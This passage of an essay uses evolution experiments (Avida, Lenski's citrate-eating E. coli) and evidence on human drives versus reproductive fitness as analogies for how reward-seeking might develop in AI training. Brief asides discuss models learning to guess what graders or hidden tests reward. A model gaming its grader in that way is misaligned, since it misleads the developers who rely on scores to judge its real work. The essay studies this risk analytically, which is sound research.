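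In Avida, a given instruction mutates into another given instruction about once in 10,000 copies. If the first mutation halves fitness, the second occurs before the lineage dies out in about one case in 5,000. A given letter of bacterial DNA changes only about five times in ten billion copies, so the equivalent chance in bacteria is about one in a billion. Large bacterial populations partly offset the lower mutation rate, but Barton and Zuidema seem right that most real organisms could rarely evolve complex functions this way. The experiment is better evidence that helpful intermediate steps can lead to complex functions than that harmful ones can.

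### Who chose the rewards

The experimenters wrote the reward table before any program had evolved, and they chose to reward the simpler functions. Barton and Zuidema noted that EQU depended on the helpful steps that this table allowed. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) reported a more general complaint from the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala: "Computers can give you only what you put in."

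Lenski's team wrote that some readers might think they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They answered that Darwin's theory requires useful simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when they removed those rewards. Lenski told O'Neill that the environment has to favour some of the transitional forms, though not all of them.

This is a good reply to the charge of cheating. To test the theory that complex functions evolve where the intermediate steps are rewarded, an experimenter has to control whether they are rewarded. The team also rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except the trivial one that repeats its input, with larger rewards for harder functions, rather than picking out a path to EQU. Still, these functions are closely related, because programs build all of them from nands, so almost anything a program learned was likely to be useful for EQU.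 The result shows that a complex function can evolve when the steps to it are rewarded, but it leaves open how often real environments reward such steps.

AI training resembles Avida in that developers write the rewards. They don't usually intend to reward the steps towards reward-seeking, but a grader that rewards correct answers to hidden tests may also reward guessing what the tests contain.

### Bacteria that came to eat citrate

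In 1988 Lenski started his other experiment, in which nobody planned any intermediate rewards. He put twelve nearly identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks. Every day someone moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where it multiplies a hundredfold over six to seven generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive.

The liquid contains a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate, a potential food that *E. coli* can't live on when oxygen is present, as it is in the flasks. Microbiologists have long used this inability to help identify the species. The bacteria can digest citrate once it is inside the cell. They also have a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries it in, but they use that gene only when there is no oxygen.

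This went on for more than 30,000 generations, during which each population produced billions of mutations, enough to try every typical single-letter change many times over. In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, which had been the cause every other time, and discarded the culture. They restarted the population from its frozen sample of generation 33,000, and within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. This time they tested the bacteria and found *E. coli* with that population's own mutations, growing on citrate. Frozen samples showed that weak citrate users had been present since about generation 31,500.

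The change might need either one extremely rare mutation, equally unlikely at any time, or a mutation that had an effect only in bacteria that had already acquired certain others. Gould once imagined replaying the tape of life to see whether the same creatures would evolve again, but *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) quotes his regret that "we can't possibly perform the experiment." Lenski's laboratory could perform it on a small scale because it had kept frozen ancestors of its bacteria.

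The team revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Some went back into flasks for about 3,700 generations, while others sat in enormous numbers on plates of citrate for weeks. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) report in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* that 270 starting strains produced 17 new citrate users, all from strains of generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor produced none in more than eight trillion cells. The result of the largest of the three replay experiments could plausibly have been due to chance (p = 0.08), but the combined result of all three is very unlikely to have been (p < 0.0001). Something in the population's earlier history had made the change more likely, though it still took a mutation that occurred in fewer than one in a trillion cells per generation.

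### A gene under a new switch

Blount and colleagues then read the genomes of 29 strains from this population. All nine citrate users had extra copies of a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that contains *citT*. A single mutation had copied this stretch and left the copy next to the original, which put one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene. A promoter is a piece of DNA that works as a gene's switch, and this one is on when oxygen is present. The transporter itself had not changed, so this was co-option by rewiring.

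To check the explanation, the team put the new arrangement into a late strain that couldn't use citrate. The strain could then use it, but only barely. It took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, and transfers in the experiment come every 24 hours. Even so, it was about 1 per cent fitter than its unmodified parent.

Later mutations improved the trait. Some lineages made more copies of the rearranged stretch, up to nine, and presumably produced more transporter. This transporter brings citrate in only by sending succinate or a similar nutrient out. Another mutation switched on a second transporter that recovers the lost nutrient, so the cell could exchange it for more citrate (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). By about generation 33,000 the bacteria were using the citrate well, and the population grew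 to several times its former size.

The 2012 team called the three stages potentiation (the trait becomes possible), actualization (it appears) and refinement (it becomes useful). Many different mutations could produce actualization. All 19 citrate users that the team examined from the replays had a mutation affecting *citT*. Eight had duplications, no two with the same ends. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA carrying a promoter had landed in front of the gene. One had a large stretch of DNA reversed, and another had a deletion that probably created a new promoter.

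The potentiating mutations are harder to identify. The ancestor grew poorly and erratically on citrate when the team gave it many copies of the rearranged gene, while a late strain with the same copies grew well. The late strain's other mutations therefore helped the new trait to work. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) identifies one such mutation. It made an enzyme of central metabolism more active, which helped the bacteria grow on acetate before they could use citrate and later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction. Citrate use also depends on many older genes. *Probing the deep genetic basis of a novel trait in Escherichia coli* (Jagdish, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports a preliminary screen that found 111 genes it seems to require, about a third of them in core metabolism. As with EQU, one mutation completed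 a function that depended on many parts.

### A small gain against larger ones

Results from Leon and colleagues complicate the idea that the citrate mutation had to wait for earlier mutations to prepare the way. They inserted one active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into 23 later strains that could not yet use citrate, then made each modified strain compete against an unmodified twin. The insertion raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1 per cent, though this is close to the smallest difference such tests can detect. In the strain closest to the first citrate users, it raised fitness by about 2.4 per cent. But it was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it lowered fitness by more than 20 per cent because the bacteria took much longer to start growing.

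So the first step towards using citrate was probably available from the start, and it gave a small benefit. Leon and colleagues argue that it didn't spread because other mutations, which improved growth on glucose, gave larger benefits. Suppose that one lineage outgrows the ancestor by 1 per cent per generation and another by 10 per cent. After 100 generations, the first has grown 2.7-fold relative to the ancestor, and the second nearly 14,000-fold. Bacteria in this experiment don't exchange genes, so the lineage with the small gain can't acquire the mutations behind the large one, and it disappears. Some of the mutations that spread later made the citrate step harmful for thousands of generations. The step could succeed again only when further mutations had restored its benefit and progress on glucose had slowed.

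Another laboratory's results fit this account. When it selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate, citrate users evolved much faster than in Lenski's flasks, through equivalent mutations. Evolving citrate use looks much less improbable when it is the best available improvement than when it has to compete with easier ones.

After citrate use had spread, bacteria that couldn't use citrate were still better at competing for glucose, and they were still present at generation 40,000. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of the two types later came to eat nutrients that the other released. So a strategy that opens up a much larger supply of food can coexist with an older one that is better at a narrower task.

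### Conditions for assembly by steps

Intermediate forms have to be beneficial, or at least survive until the next step. In Avida, removing the rewards for all of them cut the success rate from 46 per cent to zero. To judge whether reward-seeking could develop step by step, someone would have to measure whether each habit raises the score of a model that lacks the later ones, because the score of the finished strategy doesn't show whether the earlier habits helped on their own.

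A step also has to be beneficial enough to compete with its rivals, which the citrate experiment shows better than Avida does. If this carries over to AI training, habits of guessing what the grader will reward would grow little while a model was still improving quickly at the tasks themselves, and more once that improvement had slowed. The comparison is loose, because a single network can learn two things at once, while two lineages of bacteria can't combine their mutations.

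Any one missing step matters less when a function can evolve by many routes. Avida's programs could reach EQU through very different sets of simpler functions, so removing one or two rewards lowered the success rate only to 34 per cent. At the other extreme, the cortisol receptor has only one known set of preparatory mutations. Nobody can tell in advance which of these cases a new function will resemble. An outcome that depends on earlier steps isn't necessarily rare, either. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that this kind of dependence was frequent in populations of starving bacteria, yet the populations evolved in very similar ways.

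Time helps only if the other conditions hold. The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, although they had as much time as the others and tested more programs. In the bacterial experiment, eleven of the twelve populations still could not use citrate after more than 60,000 generations, even though all twelve had citrate in their medium and carried the same unused gene for taking it up.

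Whether EQU evolved also depended on chance. With every simpler function rewarded, 27 of the 50 Avida populations still failed to evolve EQU in the time they had, and they differed from the other 23 only in the random numbers that drove their mutations. A researcher who had run one population could have concluded, with about equal justification, that EQU evolves readily or that it doesn't evolve at all.

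## Sugar, sex and status: how well human drives track reproduction

Natural selection produced motives as well as organs, and the human drives for sugar, sex and status are easy to observe. An adaptation-executer simply follows these drives, while a fitness-maximizer chooses its acts to increase its reproductive success. In the conditions in which the drives evolved, the two would have behaved much alike. They behave differently once people can satisfy a drive without leaving descendants. Researchers can now look for this difference because in much of the world food is plentiful, contraception is cheap and incomes are high.

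A fitness-maximizer in these conditions would spend spare money on having more children. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* points out that biologists generally expect animals to breed more when resources are abundant. Birth rates should therefore have risen with living standards, and within a country the rich should have larger families than the poor. Couples would use contraception only to time births, or when another child would reduce their eventual number of descendants. Men would compete to donate sperm, since a donor gets children without paying to raise them. Most people never consider donating, although the blogger dynomight argues in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that no other reproductive strategy is nearly as effective, and mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children.

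Parents with small families may still be maximizing fitness, because a child who gets more food, schooling and attention may go on to have more children. For example, a couple with two children who each have four children has eight grandchildren, while a couple with six children who each have one child has six. Biologists call this the trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring. To test whether parents with small families are maximizing fitness, researchers have to find out whether those parents would have had more descendants if they had had more children.

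### Sweetness without calories

For most of human history the sweetest foods were things like fruit and honey, which were worth a long walk. Shops now sell far more sugar than anyone needs, and people still like it even though eating a lot of it rots their teeth and contributes to obesity and diabetes. Many also buy drinks sweetened with aspartame, which taste sweet but have almost no calories. Sweeteners probably satisfy the drive for sugar only in part, because mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar, apparently from its effects after they swallow it.

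People buy sweet drinks that contain no calories, so the drive is clearly aimed at sweetness, a proxy for calories. But the diseases that sugar contributes to mostly appear after people have had their children, so the drive probably reduces their number of descendants only slightly.

### Sex without children

Sex is more directly tied to reproduction. By United Nations estimates, women now have about 2.2 children each on average, less than half as many as in the early 1960s, and more than 800 million women use modern contraceptives. Birth rates have generally fallen as countries became richer, a pattern demographers call the demographic transition. In most of Europe, the first stage began in the later nineteenth century, and the number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three. In the second stage, since about 1970, women have gone from having their first child in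 their early twenties to having it at around thirty, and they often end up with fewer than two children. Living standards rose during both stages, so a population of fitness-maximizers should have had more children.

Some of the decline may be involuntary. *Current global status of male reproductive health* lists pollutants that can damage fertility as a possible cause, along with contraception, falling child mortality, housing costs and longer education.

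Contraceptive technology can't be the whole explanation either. According to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002), birth rates began to fall detectably in most of Europe and North America between 1880 and 1920, and in France at the start of the nineteenth century. This was long before the pill, so couples must have relied on methods such as late marriage, abstinence and withdrawal. To go to that much trouble, they presumably wanted fewer children, or wanted other things more. The sex drive no longer had to lead to children, but other motives determined how many children people had.

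A fitness-maximizer might use contraception too, to raise a few children well, so its popularity alone doesn't settle the matter.

### Status and the number of children

Anthropologists have studied status and reproduction in many societies without modern contraception. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and their reproductive success by such things as the number of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so differences in status accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the differences in reproductive success.

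The researchers had suspected that status might matter less among foragers, because many of them live in fairly equal groups. But the figure was almost the same for foragers (0.18), gardeners who farm with simple tools (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). It was 0.29 for herders, but that is based on few data. Among other male primates, the figure for rank and mating success is 0.80, but the comparison is loose because the human data mix several measures of success. A wish for status was therefore a useful drive for men in these societies, but a fairly poor guide to which of them would leave the most children.

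In rich countries the relationship is weaker and sometimes reversed. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that resources or power were associated with more children in the available pre-industrial data, but that studies of populations after the demographic transition found either no relationship or a negative one. The negative relationship is clearest for women's education. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had 2.77 children on average, those with a high school diploma 2.22, those with a bachelor's degree 1.95 and those with a graduate degree 1.43. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women of higher social position in Chile also had fewer children.

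For men, by contrast, von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies of industrial societies in which richer men have slightly more children, largely because poorer men are more often childless. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe research on Swedish men aged 45 to 55 in 2000, in which low-status men were at high risk of having no marriage partner. Lower-status men were also more likely never to have married in Britain, the United States, Mexico, South Africa and several other countries.

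So status still helps a man find a partner, as it did before, but having partners now leads less reliably to having children. Kaplan and Lancaster mention some evidence that high-status men in contemporary societies have more sexual encounters than other men but no more children.

### Fathers and grandfathers in Albuquerque

For years, specialists assumed that people in industrial countries weren't maximizing fitness, since they had few children and many had none. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that this assumption is partly why researchers neglected these populations, and adds that many early studies were theoretical. One of the first direct tests took place in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

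Between 1990 and 1993, interviewers approached every man who looked over 18 at the county office that issues driving licences (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999). About 7,100 men gave a private seven-minute interview. The researchers invited those aged 25 or over who had come for a licence or a photo ID to take part in a longer interview, and about 1,325 accepted. These interviews lasted two to six hours and covered each man's jobs, marriages and children.

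Kaplan and three co-authors published the main result in 1995. The men with the most children, more than twelve, also had the most grandchildren. If the men had chosen family sizes that maximized their grandchildren, those with about the usual number of children, two, should have had the most grandchildren. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but they had as many children of their own as anyone else.

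Few men have more than twelve children, so that end of the comparison presumably rests on a small number of fathers. The team also interviewed only men. Other researchers have fairly criticized the sample as opportunistic, although it matched the city's census figures well. The demographer Ulrich Mueller later got similar results from other groups, including American military personnel and German physicians.

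In discussion groups that the team held in 1991, men said that the money and time needed to raise a child mainly limited the size of their families. Several Hispanic men who had grown up in large families worried about what a child needs by current standards, recalling that children used to share a bedroom, while now each child was supposed to have one. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children in modern economies no longer help produce food and that families have fewer relatives nearby to help, both of which make each child more expensive.

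### Four generations in Uppsala

A defender of the fitness-maximizing hypothesis could say that two generations are too few to test it. If parents pass wealth and education to their children, a small, prosperous family might have fewer descendants than others at first but more later. Several theoretical models allow for this. Testing these models requires records that cover several generations.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used such records. They started with every live birth at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and excluded the few people who had emigrated permanently or could not be traced, which left 13,672. They then used Swedish registers to identify nearly all of these people's biological descendants born by the end of 2009. The cohort's parents had 3.2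 children on average, and the cohort had 1.7.

Small families did raise more successful children. People from families of seven or more children had lower school marks than people from families of one or two, by a third of a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between people). Their family incomes were a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and they were much less likely to go to university. Small families helped most when the parents were already well off. The advantage was smaller but still detectable among the parents' great-grandchildren. Family size accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in education among the children and 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

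To compare numbers of descendants, the team needed a measure that could combine several generations, some of whom were still having children. They estimated how many more children each living descendant was likely to have, from Swedish birth and death rates in 2009, and multiplied this by the share of genes that the descendant had inherited from the cohort member:

estimated fitness = Σ r × v, where the sum runs over all living descendants.

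Here v is the expected number of future children, and r is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, 0.125 for a great-grandchild, and so on. Suppose a woman has two sons who will have no more children, and four grandchildren who can each expect to have 1.5 children. Her estimated fitness is 4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.5.

Estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a person had, even for the largest families. This was true of people from both higher and lower social backgrounds. The best family size for leaving descendants was therefore far above the average of 1.7. Large families lost more children young, but people from families of seven or more still had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two.

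High social position didn't lead to more descendants in the long run, either. The sons of higher-status parents had more children than other men, again because fewer of them were childless. This difference disappeared in the next generation and reversed in the one after that. Much of the reversal occurred because higher-status families have children later, and the youngest generation was still having children when the records ended.

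In Uppsala, parents who kept their families small raised their descendants' status but had fewer descendants. The team concluded that the behaviours that promote economic success now conflict with those that promote genetic success. Their study covers one region in a country with a strong welfare state, and they had no genetic data.

A more serious problem for the interpretation is that nobody assigned family sizes at random. Couples with five children may have been healthier than couples with one, or fonder of children, and may have passed these qualities on. If so, the straight line overstates what an extra child would have done for a couple who stopped at one. Similarly, animals that produce more young often keep more of them alive, but the relationship reverses when experimenters change the number of young. Even so, hidden differences could save the hypothesis only if almost every couple's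 true optimum was close to the one or two children it had. It is hard to see what would set the optimum so low in a country where nearly every child survives and a poor child goes on to have about as many children as a rich one.

### Families before cheap contraception

More children did not always mean more descendants. Genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries suggest that couples with intermediate fertility, below the median, left the most descendants over four generations. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a similar trade-off in Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It remains uncertain how general the trade-off is, and *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* found little evidence on the question in the existing literature.

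Tests among foragers, whose lives are closer to those of ancestral humans, have given mixed results. Kaplan and Lancaster describe research on the !Kung of southern Africa, where women typically gave birth about every 48 months, the interval that maximized the number of surviving children. Other researchers have criticized that analysis. Among the Ache of Paraguay, women waited longer between births than the calculated optimum, but they had their first child at about the body weight that maximized their lifetime fitness. As in Uppsala, both estimates of the best interval may be off because healthier women can have babies closer together and still keep them alive, which makes short intervals look safer than they are for other women.

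People can reproduce at close to the optimal rate without aiming to. In Kaplan and colleagues' account, a forager's wealth is food. A woman who eats well and isn't losing weight conceives sooner, while breastfeeding and hard work delay the next pregnancy. Parents who try to feed their children and themselves therefore have children at roughly the rate they can support, because the mother's body converts food into births. Once everyone has enough to eat, more money, land or cattle doesn't raise fertility in this way, and people can use that wealth for many things besides children.

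If this is right, fitness and behaviour should have started to diverge when people first owned wealth they could pass on, well before modern contraception. There is some evidence for this. Kaplan and Lancaster describe noble families in fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Portugal who left their estates to fewer and fewer heirs. They favoured sons over daughters and then the eldest son over the rest, and sent other children into monasteries and convents. This kept estates whole but meant fewer grandchildren. However, a family could bring a younger son back from the monastery if the heir died, so the practice also had some fitness benefit.

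### Wanting children and caring for kin

Many people plan for years to have children, and some freeze their eggs or go through difficult fertility treatment. Dynomight points out that birth control could in principle have ended births altogether, but reality is very far from that. This evidence counts against the idea that selection gave humans only a desire for sex, with children as an accidental result. Kaplan and Lancaster mentioned that idea in 2003 and noted that nobody had tested it.

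Care for family also appears to be among the strongest human motives. Ahra Ko and colleagues reported in 2020 that people in 27 societies generally rated looking after relatives and keeping a long-term partner as more important than finding new partners. Even students and single people put caring for kin ahead of finding a mate. These are self-ratings, though, and people may overstate their devotion to family because it reflects well on them.

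In the Albuquerque interviews, Anderson and colleagues compared how men behaved towards their own children and stepchildren, including whether the children went to college and how much money the men spent on them. Men gave most to genetic children whose mother was their current partner, and least to stepchildren from relationships that had ended. This fits a motive that follows genetic relatedness fairly closely. But men also invested in their current partner's children by other men, which the researchers interpret as effort put into the relationship. A simpler possibility is that men get attached to the children they live with, who for most of human history would mostly have been their own.

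Adoption distinguishes the two explanations better. Some couples spend a lot of money to adopt unrelated children, which satisfies a desire to bring up a child but does little or nothing to spread their genes. The same people may have very little interest in sperm donation, which would give them many genetic children but none to bring up. The drive seems to be for raising children, which is a much closer proxy for fitness than sugar is.

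Some people do aim at very large families. Women in communities such as the Old Order Amish have about six children on average, even though they live in countries where contraception is widely available. They come closer than most people to what a fitness-maximizer would do. But their usual reasons are religious duty and a view of what family life should be, and these communities also forbid some things a fitness-maximizer would want to try, such as using a sperm bank.

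Others have fewer children than they want. In the United States, according to Kaplan and colleagues, many educated people delay having children while they study, start careers and look for a suitable partner, and by then it is harder to conceive. Part of the gap between actual and fitness-maximizing family size is therefore involuntary, but probably only a small part, since most of these people wanted about two children and the number that maximized fitness in Uppsala was far higher.

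### Selection on fertility today

Low birth rates haven't ended natural selection, because some people still have more children than others for partly genetic reasons. Contraception may even increase these differences, since how many children people have now depends more on how much they want them. Goodman and colleagues describe one of the most consistent findings in this field, that selection favours people who have their first child earlier, in traditional and modern populations and in both sexes. In a study of American women, selection also favoured shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure.

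Many of these studies counted children, which would be misleading if large families produced fewer grandchildren. The Uppsala data mostly support counting children, since a person's number of children correlated with estimated long-term fitness at 0.84, and their number of grandchildren at 0.97. Medicine may be reducing selection in one respect, since people who would once have been infertile can now have children.

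Selection may eventually make human motives follow reproduction more closely, but the contraceptive pill is only about 65 years old, which is two or three generations. The formula Nilsson and Pelger applied to the eye gives a rough estimate of the change in that time. Suppose genes account for 30 per cent of the variation in how much people want children, people typically differ from the average by 20 per cent, and each generation's parents exceed the average by a tenth of that spread. The desire then grows by 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6 per cent, per generation, so the change so far would be less than 2 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but even much stronger selection would have had little effect yet.

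Such selection would strengthen anything that led to more births, including a fondness for babies, impatience to start a family, a liking for large households or carelessness with contraceptives. It needn't produce a wish for descendants as such.

### Mistaken maximizers

Perhaps people do aim to have descendants but are bad at it because their beliefs about how to get them are out of date. Data on family size can't rule this out, just as a model's test score can't show whether it was seeking reward. A chess program can lose even though it selects moves to win, and on this view a couple who stop at two children are likewise pursuing descendants badly.

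If people were trying to maximize their descendants and were only mistaken about how to do it, learning the facts should change their behaviour. People in rich countries know that they could have more children and that those children would almost certainly survive, yet they still want two. Dynomight, writing about how selection produced human goals, estimates that understanding their origin had reduced the desire to pursue them by "Essentially zero." That is one person's introspection, but biologists, who know better than most what selection favours, also appear to have plenty of other interests.

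Another defence of the hypothesis is that fitness also includes helping relatives reproduce, whereas Goodman and colleagues counted only direct descendants. Someone without children might make up for it by helping a sister have more children. But a child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece or nephew only a quarter, so the help would have to result in two extra nieces or nephews for each child the helper didn't have. In countries where most sisters also have one or two children, very few people can be doing this.

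The evidence from rich countries is therefore strong that the drives never merged into a single reproductive goal, but much weaker on why they didn't. Foragers can't settle that question, because separate drives and a wish for descendants would lead them to nearly the same behaviour. Modern populations can't either, because they haven't lived in the new conditions long enough to show what selection would do. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists as one possible explanation that selection never shaped human psychology to optimize family size, and leaves open whether it could have. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides have argued, on theoretical grounds, that selection could not have done so.

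## Why natural selection builds many drives rather than one wish for offspring

Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection acts on lineages over many generations and can't intervene in an animal's individual choices. What the animal does depends on the mechanisms it inherited and the situation it perceives. *From Evolution to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1987) compares behaviour with digestion. People inherit teeth, saliva and an acid-filled stomach, and digestion is what happens when these work on food. In the same way, they inherit brain mechanisms, and behaviour is what happens when these work on information.

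For example, a newly hatched herring gull pecks at a red dot on its parent's beak, which prompts the parent to bring up food. This keeps the chick alive, even though the chick doesn't need to understand what food is and its parent doesn't need to know that a well-fed chick may one day breed.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, therefore described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. Suppose Susan salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt raises her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how well that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

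In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) thought that some evolutionary researchers confused what selection favours with what animals aim for. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, so people call gene-spreading the "goal" of evolution, and it is then easy to assume that it is also the animal's goal. The paper quotes the primatologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the different ways of life within a species all come from one rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, applied in different circumstances.

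Because humans spent more than 99 per cent of their history as hunter-gatherers, Cosmides and Tooby expected people in modern conditions to do some things that reduce their fitness. Small families in rich countries fit that expectation.

One might object that an adaptation-executer can also be a fitness-maximizer. A chess program only executes instructions, but that is how it tries to win, so perhaps executing adaptations is how an organism tries to spread its genes. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) makes a related comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the positions it reached by which pieces were left and how they were arranged. These scores resemble drives because they give value to things that usually lead to winning.

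A chess program, however, gives up its queen if its search finds that this leads to checkmate, because the queen's value is only a stand-in for the chance of winning. Human drives don't stop when they can't lead to offspring. A couple who know that their contraceptives will prevent a pregnancy still want sex.

### Could anything aim at fitness?

Tooby and Cosmides also made the stronger claim that a goal such as "have as many offspring as possible" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". If they are right, neither natural selection nor a programmer could build a fitness-maximizer.

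Part of their argument is that the possible courses of action multiply too fast to evaluate. If a person could do only one of 100 things each minute, there would be 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six and 10¹²⁰ after an hour. No system could work out how each sequence would affect its number of descendants, so it needs built-in guidance that lets it ignore nearly all of them.

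But chess also has far more possible games than any computer can examine, and programs still choose moves to win. They search a small part of the possibilities and rely on rough scores for the rest. The argument shows that a fitness-maximizer would need shortcuts. It would also need specialised skills, because recognising a face takes different machinery from judging a distance or learning a grammar. One goal could still direct all these skills.

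Their other main reason is that a system learning by trial and error has to tell success from failure, and success means something different in seeing depth, avoiding infection and choosing a mate. The common feature is their effect on fitness, which an individual can't observe. A pregnant woman can't see how one meal changed her chances of having a healthy baby. But if women who felt sick at the smell of certain harmful foods had more healthy babies, the aversion would spread over thousands of generations without anyone knowing the reason. Tooby and Cosmides give a similar account of why people raised in the same household usually feel no sexual interest in one another, which prevents inbreeding.

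This is a better argument, but it is about learning by trial and error what a goal requires, and an agent can pursue a goal without ever seeing the result. Someone who plants oaks for their great-grandchildren acts on beliefs about how trees grow. Registers covering ninety years allowed researchers in Uppsala to estimate how family size affected long-term fitness, and a parent who read their paper could act on that estimate.

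So the strong claim is probably wrong as it stands. A programmer could write a program that chooses its actions by their estimated effect on the number of its copies. The program might do very badly because its estimates would be poor, but it would have the goal. A more useful question is when an agent with such a goal would leave more descendants than an agent with drives. Economists have studied this question because they want to know where people's preferences come from.

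### A liking that corrects a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people like food and sex when only descendants count in evolution. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating something that may be dangerous to get. Each choice gives the agent some probability of success, meaning survival and reproduction. The true benefit of accepting, Δ, is the probability of success after accepting minus the probability after rejecting.

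The agent doesn't know Δ. It has signals, such as how plentiful game seems to be, and uses them to form an estimate, δ. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and it may also get a fixed satisfaction, y, from the act of accepting. It accepts if

y + δ > 0.

If y is zero, the agent cares only about success and eats only when it believes eating will help it reproduce. If y is positive, it has a built-in liking for eating and will sometimes eat against its own judgement.

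The agent is undecided when δ is exactly −y, which makes this the cut-off between accepting and rejecting. The best y is the one for which the true benefit averages zero at the cut-off:

E(Δ, given that δ = −y) = 0.

If the true benefit at the cut-off were positive, the agent would be rejecting options just below it that would help on average, and a slightly stronger liking would leave it with more descendants. If the benefit were negative, the agent would be accepting harmful options, and a slightly weaker liking would be better.

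For example, suppose the agent always underestimates food, perhaps because it knows nothing about vitamins, and the true benefit averages 0.1 more than its estimate, δ. At the cut-off, the true benefit is −y + 0.1, which is zero if the agent's liking, y, is 0.1. If food then becomes so plentiful and sugary that the true benefit averages δ − 0.1, the agent's liking stays at 0.1 because it is inherited.

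| Agent's estimate (δ) | True benefit in the old world | True benefit in the new world | Choice with no liking | Choice with a liking of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | accept | accept |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 | accept | accept |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 | reject | accept |
| −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.25 | reject | reject |

In the old world, the agent with the liking chooses correctly in every row, while the agent without it wrongly rejects the food in the third. In the new world, the agent with the liking is wrong in the second and third rows, and the other agent is wrong only in the second. If all estimates between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally common, the liking makes the agent's total loss in the new world four times as large.

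If the agent's estimates are right on average, so that the true benefit is δ, the best y is zero. A liking of 0.1 would do harm, because the agent would accept options that it correctly believed to be slightly bad. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that for an agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world, a goal of descendants alone does strictly better than a goal that also values eating and sex. In this model, selection favours a wish for descendants whenever the agent knows enough. This result matters for AI systems that learn a great deal before anyone reinforces them.

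An agent can sometimes do without likings even if its understanding is incomplete. If it thought every benefit and harm was twice its real size, it would still be right about which options helped, and the best y would still be zero. The best y depends on whether the agent misjudges options at the cut-off between helping and harming.

### Why likings can be strong

A liking is useful where people would otherwise choose wrongly, so a strong liking for something doesn't mean it is especially valuable. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people need no separate liking for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it.

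The liking also has to be stronger where an agent's information is poor. Suppose the true benefit averages a + bδ, where δ is the agent's estimate and b is small if that estimate is a poor guide to the truth. The best liking is then a/b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, it is 0.2. With b = 0.01 it is 10, and since no estimate can be lower than −1, the agent accepts every time. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can decide not to blink, but only for a few seconds, and it is hard to think of reliable information that would have made a longer stare a good idea.

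They explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a one in a thousand chance of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise uneventful. Someone who wrongly believed the swamp was safe could cross it every day for a year and have a 69 per cent chance of surviving, and each safe crossing would seem to confirm the mistake. Now imagine a mushroom that kills two in a thousand of the people who eat it and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per use, but nearly everyone who tries it survives and learns to avoid it, so a built-in fear is more useful for the swamp.

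By the same reasoning, the best liking for something can change with the situation. In one example, the agent has better information about the dangers of a hunting trip than about the value of a meal in front of it. The best liking for the food is 1/8 when the agent would have to hunt for it and 3/8 when the food is already there. People who can easily leave cashews in the cupboard but can't ignore a bowl of them on the table behave in roughly this way. Selection may therefore produce separate drives for different things, and drives that are stronger in some settings than in others.

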